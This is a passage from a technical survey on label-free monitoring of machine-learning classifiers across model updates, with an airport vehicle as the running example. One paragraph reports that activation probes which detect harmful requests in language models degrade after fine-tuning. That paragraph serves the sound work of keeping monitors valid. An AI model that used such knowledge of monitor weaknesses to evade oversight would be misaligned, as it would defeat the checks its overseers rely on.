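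*WATCH* therefore runs this martingale beside a main one, whose strangeness score compares the prediction with the true answer. When the inputs change, the main martingale gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new inputs. In the survey experiments, this weighting prevented the unnecessary alarms that an unweighted martingale raised after the harmless shift. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the input-only one stays low, the likely cause is concept drift. The combination helps with diagnosis, but the main martingale needs true labels, so the two-worlds argument still applies.

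### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. A classifier is *calibrated* if 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other level. The average confidence then equals the accuracy, so the operator can estimate the error rate from $N$ unlabelled images:

$$\hat R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x_i)$$

where $c(x_i)$ is the confidence of the answer for image $x_i$. The assumption is that a classifier calibrated on old labelled data is still calibrated on the new images. Worlds A and B have the same confidences but different error rates, so the estimate can be right in at most one of them.

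The suitability filter of Pouget and colleagues is a more careful version. It uses a small statistical model to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is right, based on signals such as the highest confidence and how evenly the classifier spreads its confidence over the categories. The provider fits this model on a separate set of labelled data. The filter then compares the average probability on the labelled test set with the average on the user's unlabelled data to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin.

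The filter starts from the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen too far, and returns "suitable" only if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". That is a sensible default for a vehicle, because a shortage of data shouldn't lead to a "suitable" result. On satellite images of land use, the filter detected every accuracy loss of more than 3%, but the airport update changed the error rate by only 0.6 points.

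The assumption is most plausible when new conditions consist of familiar kinds of input in new proportions. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of clear-weather images and 6% of snow images. If the share of snow rises from 10% to 60%, its error rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%. An estimator that has learned both rates and can recognise snow will predict this rise without new labels. But if the classifier errs on 15% of images taken in freezing fog, and the estimator treats them as snow, its estimate for those images will be far too low.

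Garg and colleagues published an earlier confidence-based method in 2022. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) groups it with methods that may work well in some settings but give no guarantee, because they rely on correlations that don't hold everywhere. Comparing two models by their confidence is even riskier, since retraining can change confidence without changing accuracy.

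### Agreement between models

When two models disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, provided that each image has only one correct label. This gives a lower limit on their combined error rates without any further assumption:

$$R(f) + R(g) \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the disagreement rate. At the airport, the two error rates must add up to at least 3.0%. They actually add up to 7.4%, mainly because the models give the same wrong answer on 210 of the 10,000 images. An operator who assumed that the models never fail together, and that they are equally good, would estimate an error rate of 1.5% for each, less than half the true figures.

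Nguyen and colleagues use agreement less directly. Their method, D3M, measures how much a model's answers could vary among models that fit the training data about equally well. It has three stages:

1. Train a network whose last layer represents a range of possible models instead of a single one. The average over this range supplies the answers that the system uses.
2. Take many samples of $m$ unlabelled inputs from familiar conditions. For each sample, draw $K$ alternative sets of answers from the range, and record the highest disagreement rate between an alternative and the answers in use.
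3. In service, compute the same figure for a new sample, and raise the alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the recorded ones.

With $\bar y_i$ for the answer in use and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th alternative, the figure is

$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}$$

D3M doesn't need labels or the training data during operation, and it needs little computation, so it could suit a vehicle. The table shows how often four methods detected a real loss of accuracy using 50 inputs. Detectron is an older disagreement method that trains new models during operation.

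| Method | Heart disease records | New photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates old from new data | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Ensemble of several networks | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron and D3M did far better than the input test on the new photographs, but the input test did best on the heart records. D3M's results on the heart records varied widely between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. D3M raised few false alarms on hospital data where accuracy barely changed over the years.

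Both disagreement methods assume that the alternatives disagree more where the model in use is wrong. If all the alternatives have learned the same mistake, they agree and the monitor raises no alarm. False alarms can occur when the inputs move into a region where the training data permit many answers, because the alternatives then disagree even if the model in use is right. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate this with a perfect classifier whose inputs shift harmlessly and another model that matches it on the training data but not on the new data.

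They also tested Detectron on health survey data. With samples of 100 inputs and no shift, it raised a false alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs (66%). This rate is so far above the 10% false-alarm level Nguyen and colleagues used for Detectron that the settings may be partly to blame.

### A learned error estimator

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than predicting the labels, since the second model may only have to recognise the kinds of input on which the first does badly. Its predictions are usually still poor, so instead of averaging them, the method flags every input whose predicted error exceeds a threshold and tracks the share of flagged inputs. They use labelled data to choose the threshold that catches the most real errors while keeping the proportion of false flags below a limit, such as 20%.

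Suppose the airport candidate makes 340 errors on 10,000 labelled images, and the estimator flags 300 images, of which 240 are errors and 60 are not. Let $P_0$ denote shares in this labelled set and $P_t$ average shares in service up to time $t$. Then

$$P_t(\text{wrong}) \ge P_t(\text{flagged, wrong}) = P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_t(\text{flagged, right}) \ge P_t(\text{flagged}) - P_0(\text{flagged, right})$$

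The last step relies on the method's central assumption that false flags are no more common in service than in the labelled data. If the flagged share rises from 3.0% to 5.5%, the error rate must be at least 5.5 − 0.6 = 4.9%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm threshold is 3.4 + 1.0 = 4.4%, so the monitor raises the alarm. The real test also allows for sampling error, using a confidence sequence for the data in service. If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

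This test is cautious because the reference of 3.4% includes 100 errors that the estimator didn't flag. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the result with the 2.4% of images that were both flagged and wrong. That makes the alarm more sensitive, but it then detects a rise in flagged errors, not in all errors. If errors shift from kinds the estimator misses to kinds it flags, the alarm can go off even though the error rate hasn't changed.

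Both tests miss a rise in errors that the estimator doesn't flag. If unflagged errors increase from 1.0% to 4.0% of images and everything else stays the same, the error rate rises from 3.4% to 6.4% without an alarm.

In the experiments, the assumption held in about half the cases. In the other half, the excess of false flags was small compared with the large shifts tested, often less than one percentage point. At the airport, however, an excess of that size would be as large as the tolerance and larger than the effect of the update.

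The sensitive test was still useful for finding large shifts. On four public datasets, the training data lacked certain groups, which then returned gradually in service. The sensitive test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method was scored against a version of itself that used true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, the sensitive test's version classed 2,971 as harmful, and the simpler method's version classed 1,218.

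On American census data, with real differences between states and years, the sensitive test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms are therefore worth investigating, but because it missed over half of the harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that none has occurred.

### A monitor trained on degraded images

A group led from the University of York developed a method specifically for autonomous systems. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, damage labelled images on purpose, measure how badly the classifier copes, and train a monitor to recognise the dangerous kinds of damage. The method has seven steps:

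1. Identify conditions that could harm the classifier, and write functions that simulate their effect on an image.
2. Apply these functions to a set of clean images, in every combination and at several strengths, to produce a series of degraded datasets.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on each dataset.
4. Give each dataset a safety level according to accuracy thresholds from the system's safety analysis.
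5. Pool the images and divide them into training and test data.
6. Train the monitor to recognise the safety level from an image.
7. Evaluate the monitor on the test data.

They tried this with a classifier of German speed-limit signs that was 98% accurate on clean images. The degradations were blur and haze. Haze mixes each pixel $x$ with a fog colour $C$ at a strength $\epsilon$:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

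Applying each of the 25 combinations of two effects, at five strengths each, to 4,110 images produced 25 datasets with 102,750 degraded images in total. The classifier's accuracy on a dataset determined the operating level: normal operation at 70% or above (15 datasets), a reduced top speed between 40% and 70% (seven), and handing over to a person or stopping below 40% (three). The monitor assigned 92% of the test images to the correct level.

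This improves on a plain input detector because the monitor learns to distinguish harmless light haze from harmful heavy haze. But the 92% probably overstates how well it would work on a road. Always answering "normal operation" would be correct for 60% of the images. Vardal and colleagues also appear to have divided the data at random after degrading the images, so the test set would contain the same signs and the same 25 combinations as the training set. A fairer test would keep some signs and some strengths out of the training set, or use photographs taken in real fog.

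The method assumes that real conditions affect the classifier as the simulated ones do. Simulated haze and blur, for example, are a poor model of snow on a mechanic's coat. Vardal and colleagues call the experiment simple and plan to work on more realistic degradations.

The safety levels are also too coarse to judge most updates, since accuracy could fall from 98% to 70% and stay within the top level. An operator could adapt the idea by running the incumbent and the candidate on the same degraded datasets. If the monitor can estimate how common each condition currently is, the operator can weight both models' error rates by those estimates. This comparison would reveal if a candidate does better in haze but worse in blur, as long as the simulated conditions are realistic.

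### Consistency over time

An autonomous system sees the same object in many frames, and the object's category shouldn't change between them. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) turns such expectations into small programs that report a possible error, for instance when an object's predicted category changes rapidly in a video. These checks can find errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, which monitors based on uncertainty would miss.

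If the system tracks one object correctly through $n$ frames and the most common label appears $m$ times, at least $n - m$ labels are wrong. Suppose the incumbent classifier labels a kneeling mechanic as a person in 24 frames and as a loose object in six. The check shows that there are at least six errors, but it doesn't show which label is wrong. If the object were actually a tool case, there would be at least 24 errors.

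The check can also make the worse model look better. If the candidate labels the mechanic as a loose object in all 30 frames, it is wrong every time but never changes category. An operator who picked the model with fewer category changes would choose the candidate.

### A second sensor and shared errors

A laser or radar can supply a partial substitute for true labels, because it measures the scene in a different way. Take the question of whether there is an obstacle ahead. Let $r$ be the camera classifier's error rate on this question, $s$ the laser's, and $b$ the share of cases in which both are wrong. Since the question has only two answers, the two sensors disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement between them is

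$$d = r + s - 2b$$

Suppose that in clear weather $r$ is 3%, $s$ is 1% and the errors are independent, so $b$ is 0.03%. The sensors then disagree in 3.9% of cases. In fog, $r$ might rise to 5% and $s$ to 4%, with both sensors wrong in 3% of cases. The disagreement rate then falls to 3.0% although both sensors have become worse, so an operator who watched only that rate would think they had improved.

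Comparing two models is easier than estimating the error rate of one, because the substitute for true labels doesn't have to be very accurate. In world A, only the candidate is right on 170 images and only the incumbent is right on 110. Suppose a second source agrees with the correct model on 80% of the images in each group. It then agrees with the candidate on 136 + 22 = 158 images and with the incumbent on 88 + 34 = 122. The measured improvement is 0.36 points instead of 0.6, but the candidate still comes out ahead. In general, if a source agrees with the correct model with probability $a$, whichever model that is, it multiplies the true difference by $2a - 1$ on average, so the direction is correct on average whenever $a$ exceeds 50%.

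The source must be equally reliable for both models, and a large cloud model that supplied the candidate's training labels may well not be. In world B, where the update is a regression, suppose the cloud model agrees with the candidate on 99 of the 110 images that only the candidate gets right, and on 102 of the 170 that only the incumbent gets right. It then agrees with the candidate on 201 images and with the incumbent on 79. The regression of 0.6 points looks like an improvement of 1.2 points, and more unlabelled images would only make the operator more certain of this wrong result.

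*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem in testing before release, where an automatic labeller can count real failures as successes. One of its remedies is to correct for the labeller's errors using a sample of true labels. In one experiment, this took an average of 896 true labels, compared with 3,045 when testing used only true labels. At the airport, true labels for 100 randomly chosen disagreements would be enough to reveal a bias as strong as the cloud model's.

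## Keeping the monitor valid when the model changes

Most label-free monitors turn a signal from the classifier into an estimate of its errors, and engineers tune that conversion on one version of the model. Suppose the airport operator estimates the error rate as one minus the average confidence. In winter the old model's average confidence is 96.0% and its true error rate is 4.0%, so the estimate is exactly right. A retrained model then replaces it, with an average confidence of 98.5% and a true error rate of 5.0%. The estimate falls to 1.5% even though the true error rate has risen by one percentage point. The monitor still works as designed, but it relies on a relation between confidence and errors that held only for the old model.

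### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

A classifier gives each category $c$ a score $z_c$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's confidence is its largest probability. If retraining doubles all the scores, the top category stays the same, but with two categories, a confidence of 0.80 becomes 0.94. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolates this effect in models that match images with text by looking only at inputs whose top answer is the same before and after adaptation. Accuracy on these inputs can't change, but the adapted model is more confident about them.

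Some classifiers adapt during operation in a way that encourages this. In *test-time adaptation*, the system keeps adjusting the model on the unlabelled inputs it meets. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a well-known method called TENT, which changes only the network's normalisation layers (the parts that rescale internal values). It does so to lower the entropy of the predictions:

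$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is low when one category has nearly all the probability, so minimizing it makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) applied TENT to small photographs with one kind of noise. Although the noise stayed constant, the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) rose steadily and roughly tripled. In *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025), this kind of adaptation raised confidence at every level of image damage, most steeply where the damage was worst.

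*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tends to rise even as adapted models become more accurate than the original.

### Probes and learned error patterns

Other monitors use the network's activations, which are the numerical values its units take when it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. But a unit has no fixed role. If two units swap places together with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same answers, but a probe that reads the first unit now gets the value of the second. Retraining rarely swaps units this exactly, but it can move information around inside the network in a similar way.

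Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the damage in language models. Duan trained probes for four purposes, such as recognising harmful requests or personal data, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. Duan measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the models' numbers at lower precision reduced this chance by at least 5 percentage points in 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, did so in 43 to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data were affected most.

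New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still there in a different form. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases without labels. Duan recommends checking such monitors by default after every fine-tuning. It is doubtful that realignment would work as well for a vehicle's classifier if engineers retrain it from a new random starting point, because its internal layout may have little in common with the old one.

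A monitor that has learned the old model's typical mistakes goes out of date when the new model makes different ones. Suppose an error estimator flags 70% of the images that the airport incumbent gets wrong, and no others. Of 10,000 winter images, it flags 280, all of them real errors. The candidate repairs 170 of the incumbent's 400 errors and adds 110 new ones. If the estimator uses only the images as input, it still flags the same 280. If it flagged repaired and shared errors at the same rate, it now catches 161 of the candidate's 340 errors, or 47%, and its other 119 flags are false. The flags are the same as before, so they don't reveal this drop.

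### What each monitor needs after an update

| Monitor | How it depends on the model | Work after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance compared with laser range | Not at all | None |
| Raw images compared with stored training images | Only through the choice of reference images | Update the reference if the training data changed |
| Error rate from true labels | Scores the model's answers | Start a new record and measure a new reference risk |
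| Confidence or another uncertainty score | Reads the outputs | Recalibrate and choose new thresholds on labelled images |
| Probe on activations | Reads internal values | Realign or retrain it, then choose a new threshold |
| Learned error estimator | Learned the old model's mistakes | Retrain it on the new model's mistakes |
| Disagreement among alternative models | Compares the model with alternatives to it | Build new alternatives and record their normal disagreement |
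| Monitor trained on degraded images | Safety levels come from the old model's accuracy | Test the new model on the same images and reassign the levels |

The monitor in the last row depends on the classifier, which is easy to overlook because the monitor takes only images as input. If the new classifier performs better in haze and worse with blur, the monitor will slow the vehicle in the wrong conditions until engineers reassign the levels.

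### A test for a whole sequence of models

With test-time adaptation, the operator would have to do this work after every batch of inputs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed a way to do so without new labels. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f_k$ the version in use at step $k$. They extend the test that compares running risk with reference risk, so that each step counts the risk of the model then in use:

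$$H_0: \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(f_k) \le R_0(f_0) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t, \qquad H_1: \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(f_k) > R_0(f_0) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } t$$

Here $R_k(f_k)$ is the expected loss given all earlier unlabelled inputs, since those inputs have shaped $f_k$.

In place of true losses, the monitor uses a *loss proxy*, a quantity computed without true labels that is meant to indicate errors. Schirmer and colleagues chose the model's uncertainty, which is one minus its confidence. The monitor flags an input if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\lambda_k$. For any model and any step,

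$$P_k(\text{wrong}) = P_k(\text{flagged}) - P_k(\text{flagged, right}) + P_k(\text{unflagged, wrong})$$

Without labels, the monitor can observe only the flagged share. The method therefore assumes that false flags in service don't exceed those in the original labelled data by more than the errors that go unflagged:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{flagged, right}) \le P_0(\text{flagged, right}) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{unflagged, wrong})$$

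Averaging the first equation over all steps and inserting the assumption gives a lower bound on the running risk:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(f_k) \ge \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(\text{flagged}) - P_0(\text{flagged, right})$$

Suppose the monitor falsely flagged 1.0% of the labelled images. In service it flags 7.0% of images, 5.5 points correctly and 1.5 falsely, and it misses errors on another 0.8%. The true error rate is therefore 6.3%, and the lower bound is 7.0 − 1.0 = 6.0%. The half-point rise in false flags violates the stricter assumption behind Amoukou and colleagues' error estimator, but the bound still holds because the missed errors exceed that rise. The alarm goes off when a confidence sequence puts the bound above the reference risk plus the tolerance.

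For graded losses, the method counts a loss above a threshold $\tau$ as an error and multiplies the bound by $\tau$, which makes the bound looser.

### A new threshold for every new model

If the threshold stayed at its original value, a model that became more confident would produce fewer flags and a falling estimate, as in the opening example. The monitor therefore runs each new version on the same labelled images from the original conditions and chooses the threshold that maximises

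$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts flagged errors, $FP$ false flags and $FN$ missed errors. Take the model whose scores all double. If the best uncertainty threshold was 0.20, recalibration moves it to about 0.06, and with two categories the monitor then flags exactly the same images as before. The uncertainty doesn't have to equal the chance of an error. It only has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

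The experiments used 1,000 labelled images, but 100 worked nearly as well, with slightly later alarms when conditions worsened gradually. A small classifier that takes 5 milliseconds per image needs five seconds to process 1,000 images. This delay is negligible after a weekly update but long if a moving vehicle has to repeat the process after every batch.

Recalibration is less reliable because the labelled images come from the original conditions. A model that has adapted to snow may make mistakes on summer images that it would never make in snow, and the monitor would set its threshold to catch those mistakes. The assumption also has to cover this difference between the mistakes made in the original conditions and those made in the current ones.

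### Results on noisy photographs, portraits and satellite images

Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods with a tolerance of 5 percentage points and allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 20%. They used photographs with artificial noise (ImageNet-C), school portraits from different years (Yearbook) and satellite images of land use (FMoW).

Under the strongest noise, the error rate exceeded the limit at once, and the monitor raised the alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method. The results on the portraits were similar. The monitor raised no alarm on clean photographs, nor on the satellite images, where the error rate rose over the years but remained within the tolerance. When the noise increased gradually, the alarm came only a little later than one based on true labels.

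A simpler monitor that treated the average uncertainty as the error rate did much worse. It missed the rise in errors on the portraits for every method, and raised a false alarm on the clean photographs for one method.

The assumption held at most steps. It failed at every step only for the unadapted original model under the strongest noise, because the procedure keeps the threshold fixed when the model doesn't change. The bound then overestimates the risk. This matters for a conventional vehicle because its classifier stays the same for weeks between updates. Recalibrating after an update protects against changes in the model, but not against later changes in the weather. As with true labels, the operator should also start a new record at each update.

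### Collapse to a single answer

Adaptation can also cause *model collapse*, in which the model gives only one or a few different answers, whatever the input. Schirmer and colleagues provoked a collapse by running TENT with far too large a step size on mildly noisy photographs. After a few steps, the model assigned every image to one category. The monitor detected the rise in errors shortly afterwards, even though it uses the outputs of the collapsed model.

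The recalibration probably explains this. A collapsed model can be almost certain of its one answer, and an old threshold would then flag nothing. But the model is wrong on nearly all the labelled images, so the best threshold now flags nearly everything.

A vehicle may be a harder case. If 88% of the airport images show clear ground, a model that always answers "clear ground" would miss every person but have an error rate of only 12%, within this experiment's 20-point tolerance. Counting how often the model gives each answer is an additional check that takes little compute. One adaptation method in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* uses a similar idea in training, by making each prediction confident while keeping the predictions in a batch varied.

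### When the proxy itself stops working

Changing the threshold doesn't help if the proxy is uninformative. Some adaptation methods change only the last layer of the network, which holds one reference point, or prototype, for each category. The methods tested rescale these prototypes at every step, and Schirmer and colleagues think this made the uncertainty too similar across images to separate right answers from wrong ones. The bound became so loose that the alarm failed to go off even under severe noise. Using the distance from an image to its nearest prototype as the proxy instead gave tighter bounds. An operator who switches to another training or adaptation method may need a different proxy.

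Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires true labels from current operation, and they leave label-free warnings of its failure to future work. A few randomly chosen labels would help, but the monitoring method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, which uses such labels, is still untested with test-time adaptation. The paper leaves that combination to later work.

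### One signal for learning and for monitoring

Even with true labels, monitoring an adaptive system can be unreliable if the same errors drive both the updates and the alarm. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using programs that forecast 96 steps ahead and correct themselves as the true values arrive. Their monitor was a conformal test martingale, whose guarantee requires exchangeable error scores.

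In a simulation where the data-generating rule never changed, the monitor raised false alarms in all 60 runs. The adaptation was still improving its estimate of the noise, so the scores rose steadily, and the monitor flagged this rise as a change in the data. With the noise estimate held fixed, alarms occurred in only 1 to 3 runs. There were no alarms when the settling period before monitoring was longer.

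The problem also occurred without learning or real change. In another controlled test, forecasts made one step apart shared 95 of their 96 true values, and this overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. Consecutive video frames could similarly mislead a classifier's monitor.

Adaptation also hid lasting changes. The corrected forecasts adjusted to a change within 96 steps, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high and still showed the change clearly. At the airport, running a frozen copy of the classifier in shadow would also keep lasting changes visible, and comparing it with the adapted classifier would show whether adaptation is worthwhile. With realistic feedback delays, the adapted forecasts of Han and colleagues were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons.

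### A monitor that asks for labels

Another approach is to let the monitor request labels and use them to repair both itself and the classifier. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, call this active monitoring. They designed it for objects outside the classifier's known categories, like the dog of the first section:

1. For each known category, group the activations from the training images into clusters. Record the centre $c_i$ and radius $r_i$ of each cluster along every dimension $i$.
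2. For a new image with activations $p_i$, compute the distance $d = \max_i |c_i - p_i| / r_i$ to the nearest cluster of the predicted category. Warn if $d$ exceeds a threshold, initially 1.
3. After each warning, ask a person for the true label.
4. If the classifier was right and fewer than 90% of warnings have been justified, move the cluster centres to fit the new data and raise the threshold.
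5. If the classifier was wrong, store the image. Once enough images of a new category have accumulated, or the classifier's precision has dropped too far, retrain the network and rebuild the monitor from its new activations.

In step 4, the threshold rises by $(d - d^*)\,s^*/s$, where $d^*$ is the old threshold, $d$ is the value that triggered the false warning, $s$ is the number of labelled images in that category, and $s^*$ is the number needed to learn a new category. For example, if $d^* = 1$, $d = 1.6$, $s^* = 300$ and $s = 600$, the new threshold is 1.3.

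Lukina and colleagues trained networks on about half the categories in each of five image collections and introduced the rest during operation. Averaged over each run, 67 to 81% of this monitor's warnings were justified, the best result on four of the five collections. For comparison, they ran a monitor that warned whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold of 0.9. Its warnings sometimes became more frequent as the network learned new categories, probably because the network was less confident about them. Retraining can therefore cause a fixed confidence threshold to produce too many warnings or too few.

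Rebuilding the monitor can take longer than retraining the network. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs, retraining took about four minutes and rebuilding took 41, mainly because one step in processing the activations was slow. Lukina and colleagues intend the retrained network only to assist the monitor, not to replace the original network. An operator who installed it immediately would have to run the system for 41 minutes without a matching monitor.

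People label only the images that triggered a warning, so they will never find a kind of error that the monitor misses entirely. As before, the remedy is to review some images at random. The experiments also made learning easier than it would be in practice, because about half of the inputs initially came from unknown categories, a far larger share than an airport vehicle would meet.

### Retraining only the monitor

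In the simulated driving experiments in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella keep the driving network fixed and retrain only the monitor. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a camera image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests unfamiliar surroundings, where the car may soon leave the road.

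This monitor never reads the driving network's outputs, but it can still raise many false alarms if the network copes with conditions that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. Stocco and Tonella collect images that trigger an alarm while the car is driving well, judged by its distance from the ideal path or by the driving network's own uncertainty. They retrain the autoencoder with more weight on badly reconstructed images and compute a new threshold. In one of the best configurations, likely false alarms in sunny conditions fell from an average of 149 to 3 per track. The share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted within three seconds of happening rose from 73% to 91%.

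The simulator provides the ideal path, but a real vehicle may have no such reference. Good driving is also weak evidence that the perception was right. If the airport vehicle mistakes a kneeling mechanic for clear ground but happens to pass at a safe distance, the image would go into the retraining data as normal. After enough such cases, the monitor could stop warning about kneeling mechanics.

### Freezing the model for an episode

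A simpler design keeps the model fixed while the monitor gathers evidence. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for robots and other controlled systems in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If its value starts at 0.02, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%. Because the function is learned from data, it may be wrong, so the monitor bets against it much as the earlier test bets against a classifier.

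Engineers may update the certificate and the controller only between episodes, such as between runs of a robot. The monitor's wealth resets to 1 at the start of each episode. The false-alarm guarantee therefore only has to hold for one version of the certificate and controller at a time.

The limit on false alarms has to cover many episodes. If every trip of the airport vehicle were an episode with a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%, twenty trips a day could produce one false alarm a day on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the error budget among episodes. If 5% is spread evenly over a month of 600 trips, the wealth has to reach 12,000 instead of 20 to trigger the alarm.

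Resetting after each trip would also discard evidence of small but lasting declines, which take hundreds or thousands of labels to detect. An airport operator would do better to treat the whole period between two updates as one episode. This loses the quick response of continuous adaptation, but engineers need to recalibrate the monitor only once per update, before the vehicle drives with the new model.

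### Testing the rebuilt monitor

Stocco and Tonella list revalidation, which tests whether the new monitor still meets its requirements, as an open problem in adaptive monitoring. The operator needs labelled images that were not used to train the classifier or choose the thresholds. The operator can then compare the rebuilt monitor with the old one on these images, pairing each with the model it was built for.

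Deliberately altered models make good test cases. At the airport, engineers could prepare three: one that always answers "clear ground", one trained with many crouching people labelled as loose objects, and one that gives the candidate's answers with inflated confidence. The monitor should raise the alarm for the first two and treat the third exactly like the candidate. To test for false alarms, engineers can replay ordinary data many times in shuffled order with the complete system, including any adaptation. If the permitted probability of a false alarm is 5%, about 3 alarms in 60 replays are acceptable. Engineers should then replay the data in its original order, because shuffling removes the dependence between neighbouring images.

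The test needs many images because errors are rare. At an error rate of 3.4%, 1,000 labelled images contain about 34 errors. If the monitor flags 24 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 83%, so a serious decline after an update might go unnoticed. Engineers can add more known errors to the test, but the result then depends on which errors they chose.

The test that checks the monitor can also go out of date, for instance when winter makes the labelled summer images unrepresentative. Checking the test with another learned model would only add one more model to validate. The checks must ultimately rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier, and the best candidate is a random sample of current images labelled by people who haven't seen its answers. These reviewers make mistakes too, but updating the classifier doesn't change which ones they make.

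Those labels measure the classifier's error rate directly, so the main reason to also keep a label-free monitor is speed. If reviewers can label a random sample within an hour, the label-free monitor may not be worth rebuilding after each update.

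## What the system does after a verdict

Once the operator has evidence about the two models, it can respond in several ways and can combine some of them.

| Response | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Promote the candidate | It does better than the incumbent on present inputs, or worse by less than the tolerance, and no important slice suffers |
| Keep waiting | More labels will probably settle the question soon, and the model in charge is acceptable until then |
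| Restrict use | The better model is good enough in some conditions or at a lower speed |
| Roll back | The old model does better than the new one on present inputs |
| Retrain | Neither model is good enough, and labelled data from present conditions exist |
| Switch to a simpler safe controller | The vehicle is about to get into danger, whatever the cause |

Comparing the models shows which one should run, but not whether the vehicle may operate as usual. If even the better model fails a fixed requirement, the operator should run that model and restrict the vehicle, perhaps by lowering its speed near parked aircraft.

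Waiting can also lead to errors. At 200 encounters a day, keeping the incumbent in use for another month while a candidate that is 0.6 percentage points better runs in shadow leads to about 36 avoidable errors. If the operator has already installed a candidate that is 0.3 percentage points worse than the incumbent, waiting a month leads to about 18 extra errors.

### When rolling back makes things worse

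When the environment caused a decline, restoring the old model would put it in the same environment. At the airport, restoring the old model in winter would raise the error rate from 3.4% to 4.0%, however well it did in summer.

With an automatic rule, this mistake could happen repeatedly. Suppose the vehicle reverts to the previous version whenever its error rate exceeds 3.0%. In winter, the candidate triggers the rule, and the incumbent takes over and triggers it too. The vehicle then goes back to a still older version, which was probably trained on even fewer images of snow. To prevent this, the operator should require evidence that the older model does better on current images before reverting to it. Shadow running can supply that evidence.

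Without a shadow comparison, the timing of the decline can help show whether the update caused it. If errors rise within hours of an update and the weather, cameras and routes haven't changed, the update is the most likely cause. A rise that starts three weeks later, with the first snow, probably has another cause. An operator with ten vehicles can also install the candidate on two of them first. If errors then rise on all ten, something other than the update is the cause.

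The old model may no longer fit the rest of the system, even if it is better than the new one. Engineers may have retuned the planner and reset the monitor's thresholds for the new model, so the operator should store the model, planner settings and thresholds as one version and restore them together. Rolling back also removes whatever the update added, such as a "dog" category or the new meaning of a cone.

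### A Tesla update in October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the American road safety regulator, describes, day by day, a case where rollback helped. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla released new software to a limited group of owners testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance system. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

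Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On affected cars, Tesla disabled the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By that evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning.

The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla counted 39 customer reports that were or might have been related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries. When Tesla first filed the recall on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars already had the corrected software.

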